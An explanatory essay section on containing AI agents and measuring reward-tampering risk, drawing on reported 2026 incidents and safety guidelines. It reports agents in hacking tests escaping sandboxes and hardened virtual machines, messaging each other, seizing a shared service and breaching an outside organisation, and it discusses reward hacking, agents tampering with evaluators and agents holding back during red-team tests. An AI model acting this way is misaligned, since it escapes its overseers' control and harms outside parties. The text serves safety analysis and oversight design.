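Regular testing can reveal failures that don't show up in ordinary use. Tests should check whether an agent can reach the internet by any route, since one route may be blocked while another is open. OpenAI is developing tools that use its own models to look for weaknesses in its research systems and test whether important restrictions still hold. These tests need to continue after launch because a later change to the system may open a new route.

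### Warnings that did not stop the tests

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several warning signs and failed to act on them. It matters whether people miss a warning or see it and carry on, because a better detector only helps with the former. OpenAI gives the following sequence:

- **Around May 26.** An internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others and noticed some forbidden internet access.
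- **June 27.** A security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test and discovered that agents were using the shared service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop.
- **July 5.** After the service crashed, responders found that agents had taken control of it. OpenAI took it offline and rebuilt it.
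- **July 7.** The hacking tests resumed, and agents reached the internet again the next day.

The June investigation is in some ways more troubling than the inaction Green describes. Two weeks before the Hugging Face breach, the responders understood much of what was happening, but the test continued.

OpenAI does not explain why the staff considered this safe. They may have expected the remaining barriers to hold. They may also have thought the activity was normal, since agents in a hacking test are supposed to attack systems. Or, because several teams held parts of the evidence, each may have left the problem to the others. OpenAI says only that its incident response leaders did not recognize the importance of the agents' messages at the time of the July repairs.

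OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring of agents' reasoning. It says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. OpenAI made this claim in hindsight, and the June alert came much earlier. An alert would have prevented the breach only if someone had then stopped the tests.

A new rule may therefore matter more than the new detector. In June, the tests continued because nobody had decided to stop them. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause the activity after a severe alert unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

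Requiring staff to pause work after every alert will waste a lot of time if most alerts are false. Suppose two of 100,000 runs are dangerous and a monitor catches both, but also raises an alert in 0.1% of the safe runs. It would produce about 100 false alerts and only two real ones. Staff might then begin to dismiss alerts too quickly, so false alerts affect safety as well as productivity.

Staff can act promptly on warning signs. On July 28, AISI's staff began reviewing an alert within minutes and ended all the runs within an hour. Anthropic stopped its hacking tests the same day it found suspicious records. Both organizations responded after OpenAI announced its incident on July 21, which gave staff more reason to take such signs seriously.

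OpenAI's public warning did not have the same effect everywhere. Anthropic began its review two days later, but AISI's tests still allowed internet access when unauthorized actions began in them four days after the announcement. AISI had chosen not to have a barrier like the one OpenAI's agents had beaten. Still, the announcement showed that similar agents might attack real organizations if they could reach the internet, and GPT-5.6 Sol was used in both OpenAI's and AISI's tests.

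### Configuration and containment

Anthropic argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment, the match between a model's goals and what its developers want. Because the connection was open, the incidents don't show how well a working barrier would have resisted the same agents. The remedy may also be simpler, since people can find and close an open connection without designing a better sandbox.

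This is a good argument for barriers in general, but it doesn't justify the confidence people placed in this one. An estimate of how often containment fails has to include configuration mistakes, because they leave users as exposed as a defective design does. These mistakes may also do more damage as agents get better at finding them. OpenAI warns that groups of agents may discover and exploit a single error in an otherwise well-configured system.

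Anthropic also reports a better result for its own sandbox software. It used automated monitors to search records of recent internal tests and found no case in which a model broke through the boundary when the test ran inside that software. This is some evidence that a well-configured barrier can hold against current models. But Anthropic conducted the review itself, and its monitors may have missed something. The evidence is also weaker if few models tried to get out.

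No agent broke out of AISI's sandbox in the 122 runs, but AISI found that none tried to. The runs therefore provide almost no evidence about how well the sandbox would resist an agent that tried to escape. Confidence based on these runs alone would be misplaced, even if the sandbox is very strong.

The harm in AISI's tests was limited partly because people outside the institute were careful. The maintainer refused the code, and a member of the public who suspected a file was harmful opened it in an isolated environment. AISI describes the margin as narrow in several cases because it depended on human vigilance rather than a reliable technical barrier.

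### Do barriers cause extra risk-taking?

To show that a barrier causes extra risk-taking, researchers would need to know what the same people would have done without it. They could give developers the same agent and tasks, and randomly assign some of them a sandbox. They could then compare how much access developers with and without the sandbox granted, how carefully they checked the agent's work, and whether they paused after an alert.

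A difference between the groups would show that the sandbox changed behavior, but some change may be justified, so the researchers would also need to measure how much protection the sandbox provides. In the example at the start of this section, increasing the possible damage from 100 to 500 is reasonable for a barrier with a 1% chance of failure but harmful for one with a 4% chance. Developers with false confidence would grant the same extra access in both cases because they had not looked for evidence of the difference.

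A company could also introduce a sandbox to its teams at different times, in random order, and compare the permissions of teams that already have it with those of teams that don't yet. This would help separate the effect of the sandbox from that of better models, which would reach all the teams at the same time. Anthropic's comparison of its current access rules with those from a year earlier cannot separate these effects, because its safeguards, its models and the value of using those models all changed at once.

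In the 2026 incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI ran models without their usual safeguards in environments they believed were isolated, but the reports do not establish what the companies would have done without that belief. They might have canceled the tests, kept the safeguards on, or accepted the risk. No published study appears to show that a containment barrier caused AI developers to take more risk than its strength justified. The evidence that people overestimated their barriers is much stronger than the evidence that the barriers made them less careful.

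## What can be claimed for an imperfect barrier, and how to test the claim

Nobody can test the statement that an agent "is contained" without knowing which agent, which route and how much risk the speaker has in mind. Designers can replace it with a limited claim, which has five parts:

- **Route.** The way of reaching the reward process that the barrier closes.
- **Capability.** The agents it should stop, including their tools, their number of attempts, and whether they can work together.
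- **Period.** How long the claim lasts before someone has to test it again.
- **Residual risk.** The chance that an agent gets through by this route anyway.
- **Withdrawal.** The events that would end the claim early.

In a hypothetical example, designers might claim that a particular model has at most a 1% chance of changing the evaluator's code in its next 1,000 attempts. They would withdraw the claim after three months, or sooner if an agent changed the code, the records had a gap, or a stronger model arrived. Under such a rule, AISI's judgment that open internet access was acceptable would have lapsed when AISI began testing more capable models.

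### Leak rates in the Orange Book

Computer security has a precedent for tolerating a known weakness within a stated limit. The US Department of Defense's *Trusted Computer System Evaluation Criteria* (1983), known as the Orange Book, defined security classes for computer systems and addressed covert channels, the unintended routes for information that made Lampson's confinement problem difficult. According to *Architectural Implications of Covert Channels*, such a channel may need considerable processing to send one bit, so its speed matters as well as its existence.

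The Orange Book called a channel "high" if it could carry more than 100 bits per second, roughly the speed of many computer terminals at the time, because a system that could leak data as fast as a terminal displayed it could hardly be called secure. Slower channels were often built deep into a system's design and were expensive to remove, so the Orange Book considered those below 1 bit per second acceptable in most settings.

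Even an acceptable leak rate can be dangerous if the secret is short. At 1 bit per second, a one-megabyte document takes about 93 days to leak, but a 128-bit encryption key takes about two minutes.

### A comparable quantity for tampering

A reward function may be even more fragile than a key. The rock parameter in the gridworld has only two possible values, so one bit is enough to flip it. Limiting the flow of information into the reward function to 1 bit per second would delay the agent by only a second.

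Some tampering does add up gradually. In REALab, moving one of the blocks corrupts the reward only temporarily, and the model in Lyu and colleagues' experiment had earned hundreds of undeserved rewards before it began to exploit the judge. In such cases, designers could set a limit on the number of corrupted rewards per training step.

If tampering lasts until someone repairs it, they could instead measure the share of time for which the reward is corrupted. Suppose a barrier holds for an average of U days before an agent beats it, and people then take an average of D days to discover and undo the tampering. In the long run, the corrupted share is

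D / (U + D)

| Days until the barrier fails (U) | Days until repair (D) | Share of time corrupted |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50% |
| 1,000 | 100 | 9% |
| 100 | 10 | 9% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.1% |

Making repairs ten times faster therefore helps as much as making the barrier last ten times longer. But the repair has to include the agent, because it may keep what it learned from corrupted rewards after the designers restore the reward function. D has no limit if the tampering hides itself or does damage that nobody can undo. In those cases, designers have to limit the chance that tampering succeeds even once.

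### How many tests a claim needs

If n independent attempts to beat a barrier all fail, designers can be 95% confident that the chance of success per attempt is below about 3/n. Showing that this chance is below 1 in 1,000 therefore takes about 3,000 failed attempts. The claim about the evaluator requires many more. To keep the risk of any success in 1,000 attempts below 1%, the chance per attempt must be below about 1 in 100,000, which would take about 300,000 failed attempts to establish. If a monitor stopped the agent after 10 attempts, about 3,000 failed test attempts would be enough.

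These figures apply only if the attempts are varied, unlike Atinafu and Cohen's scripted attacks, and if the agents really try to get out, unlike those in AISI's runs.

OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published in October 2026, describes how the company used its strongest models to attack its own containment, a practice called red-teaming. The models escaped hardened virtual machines, found new paths to the internet, and communicated between tasks that were supposed to be isolated. OpenAI strengthened its defenses before resuming training. After a repair like this, designers have to restart their count of failed attempts, because the earlier ones were against a different barrier.

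### Safety cases

Limited claims about several protections can form part of a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Industries where failures can kill people have long used safety cases. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) applies the idea to both developing and deploying advanced AI systems, and counts a system as safe enough if it does not pose unacceptable risk.

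For reward tampering, the main claim might be that the observed reward will stay close to the intended reward throughout a training run. Designers could support it with tests of the barriers, evidence that the agent gains little by tampering, and drills showing that staff would notice tampering in time. They would also have to argue that these protections are sufficient together, since each might depend on another and they could fail at the same time.

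### OpenAI's guidelines for training

After the summer's incidents, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run with a frontier model. OpenAI calls full safety cases "an aspirational north star" and acknowledges that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power because new abilities emerge as models improve.

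The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* describes the guidelines, which cover reinforcement learning but not deployment:

- **Alignment training.** This is the first line of defense. Developers should avoid rewarding reward hacking, check training data with both AI agents and people, and adjust graders to penalize models that exploit the training environment. They should track how often models recognize tests, with thresholds that block further progress. Automated graders should not see a model's step-by-step reasoning, so that training does not teach the model to disguise it.
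- **Containment.** Developers should repeatedly red-team their sandboxes, the systems that host them, and every service a model could touch. The attackers should include saved versions of the models being trained. Records of agents' actions should go into storage that nobody can later alter.
- **Monitoring.** A live system should catch as many misaligned actions as possible, alert a person on call, and automatically pause the affected run before it causes harm.

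According to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, the guidelines also recommend that several senior managers review the safety case, each with the power to veto the run. A run should pause automatically if nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where they have used a misaligned model, for example to grade other models, so that they can undo its influence. Tracing is especially relevant to reward tampering because a corrupted grader could pass its errors on to every model it trains.

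OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company judges whether the "combined protections are sufficient" for a model's capabilities and access, without requiring each protection to be sufficient alone. The company relies more on sandboxes and monitoring during training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, and more on alignment and other controls as the model gains access. But developers need to test each protection under the assumption that the others have failed. Otherwise, they might accept a weak sandbox because the model seems aligned, and weak evidence of alignment because the model is in a sandbox.

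Red-teaming a barrier with agents told to escape measures how often it fails when an agent is trying to get past it. The measured rate may still underestimate the risk if an agent trained by reward would search longer for a way out than one following an instruction, or if the test agents hold back.

Some claims about monitoring are easier to measure. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that OpenAI can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction, but a person or an automatic system must first give that instruction. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a September incident in which monitoring took up to 15 minutes to flag an agent that had reached the internet, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI now stops a training run automatically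 when monitoring detects internet access, so stopping the run no longer has to wait for a person, though it still depends on how quickly monitoring detects the access.

OpenAI also replayed records of the July incident through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents left their sandbox. Agents in a recording cannot change their behavior to avoid the monitor, so a live test would be stronger evidence. All these figures come from OpenAI itself.

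### Criticism of the guidelines

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thinks that following the guidelines in full would greatly improve on current practice but would not amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries that the guidelines rely on listing risks, which, like routes to the reward, are hard to list completely.

Mowshowitz would also count an attempt to tamper as a misalignment incident even if a barrier blocks it or the agent gives up. A blocked attempt contradicts any claim that the agent has no reason to tamper, and so is grounds for withdrawing that claim.

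A broader criticism is that people may not act on the documents. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* covers the departure of David Robinson, who wrote safety reports for OpenAI and blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule. He was not discussing the guidelines specifically, but if he is right, a veto will achieve little unless managers are willing to use it to delay a launch.

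Outsiders have also struggled to see who holds such powers. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes an analysis by University of Oxford and SaferAI researchers of public documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The researchers found a named role that could approve temporary use of a model before an audit finished, but none that could withdraw the approval. OpenAI's later guidelines partly fill this gap for training by naming the senior roles that should have a veto.

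A Hindustan Times editorial, *Companies need to prove their safety measures work*, also points out that even an independent auditor sees only what a company allows. It calls for companies to disclose serious near misses and for auditors to have access that the company cannot revoke. Without such access, outsiders might never learn of an event that requires a claim to be withdrawn.

### Grading sandboxes

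The Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, published in March 2026, is meant to compare sandboxes on a common scale. As the chief executive of Coder explains in TechRadar, it divides a sandbox into seven layers: isolation from the host computer, resource limits, files, network, credentials such as passwords, control over actions, and records. It grades each layer on how strongly it is enforced.

| Grade | Enforcement |
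|---|---|
| 0 | None |
| 1 | The software inside can ignore the limit or go around it |
| 2 | Other software enforces the limit, but an operator could reconfigure it |
| 3 | The core of the operating system enforces the limit, and nobody can reverse it once it is applied |
| 4 | The protected resource does not exist inside the sandbox |

The taxonomy counts data theft as addressed only if files, network and credentials all have at least grade 2. When products are combined, it uses the highest grade at each layer. This assumes that the stronger product covers every path the weaker one leaves open, and that combining them adds no new faults. The project has graded 26 products, mostly from their documentation, but it also provides a tool for testing a real sandbox.

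TechRadar's contributor notes that the taxonomy does not grade what happens after containment fails, and that it grades the quality of records but not how fast a warning reaches a person. For reward tampering, the taxonomy also leaves out the person who rates the agent. An assistant in a sandbox with grade 4 at every layer could still ask that person a leading question.

A barrier's grade describes how it works, not how often agents get past it, so the grade can stay the same while agents become able to defeat the barrier. The contributor estimates that the network barrier in OpenAI's July test was grade 2, which would have met the taxonomy's requirement for that layer, yet the agents got past it. The taxonomy gives a small type of virtual machine as an example of grade 4, and OpenAI's models later escaped virtual machines the company had hardened.

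Developers therefore need a rule for when to test again. In a proposal reported in December 2026, OpenAI suggested that companies show their safeguards are adequate each time a model is about to cross a capability threshold. It would set the thresholds partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. But its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and doesn't reflect improvements from step-by-step reasoning. A model could become much better at escaping without crossing a threshold. Results from attacks on a barrier would be a better measure for claims about it, provided the attackers have at least as much time and as many tools as the agent will.

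A new model can also invalidate claims about monitoring, even if it is no more capable than the old one. Help Net Security notes that a monitor's rules remain based on the old model's behavior until someone updates them.

### A claim for the walled gridworld

For the gridworld with a wall around its parameter tiles, designers could make the following claim after checking every state the agent can reach:

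- **Route.** On this board of 25 squares, the agent cannot step on either parameter tile.
- **Capability.** This holds for any agent that can only move one square at a time and push objects, however well it plans.
- **Period.** The claim lasts as long as the board, the wall and the rules of movement stay the same.
- **Residual risk.** The risk is zero in the model the designers checked. The real program may differ from that model, or the checker may contain an error. The claim does not cover the agent's other route, avoiding the user.
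- **Withdrawal.** The designers will withdraw the claim if the agent gains a new type of action, or if a parameter ever changes without the user changing it.

The last condition would expose a mistake like the hidden cable in the earlier example, which let the agent flip the rock parameter from outside the wall. The designers would need to record each parameter change and who made it, and keep the record where the agent could not alter it.

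The designers could claim more by placing the user in a doorway that the agent must pass through before it can push anything into the goal area. The same kind of check could then confirm that no rock enters the goal area while the rock parameter is still +1, as long as the user always makes the correction. They would need evidence that the user does. If the user made the correction in all of 300 independent meetings, they could be 95% confident that the user fails less than about 1% of the time. They would have to repeat this test if they later let the agent send messages to the user.
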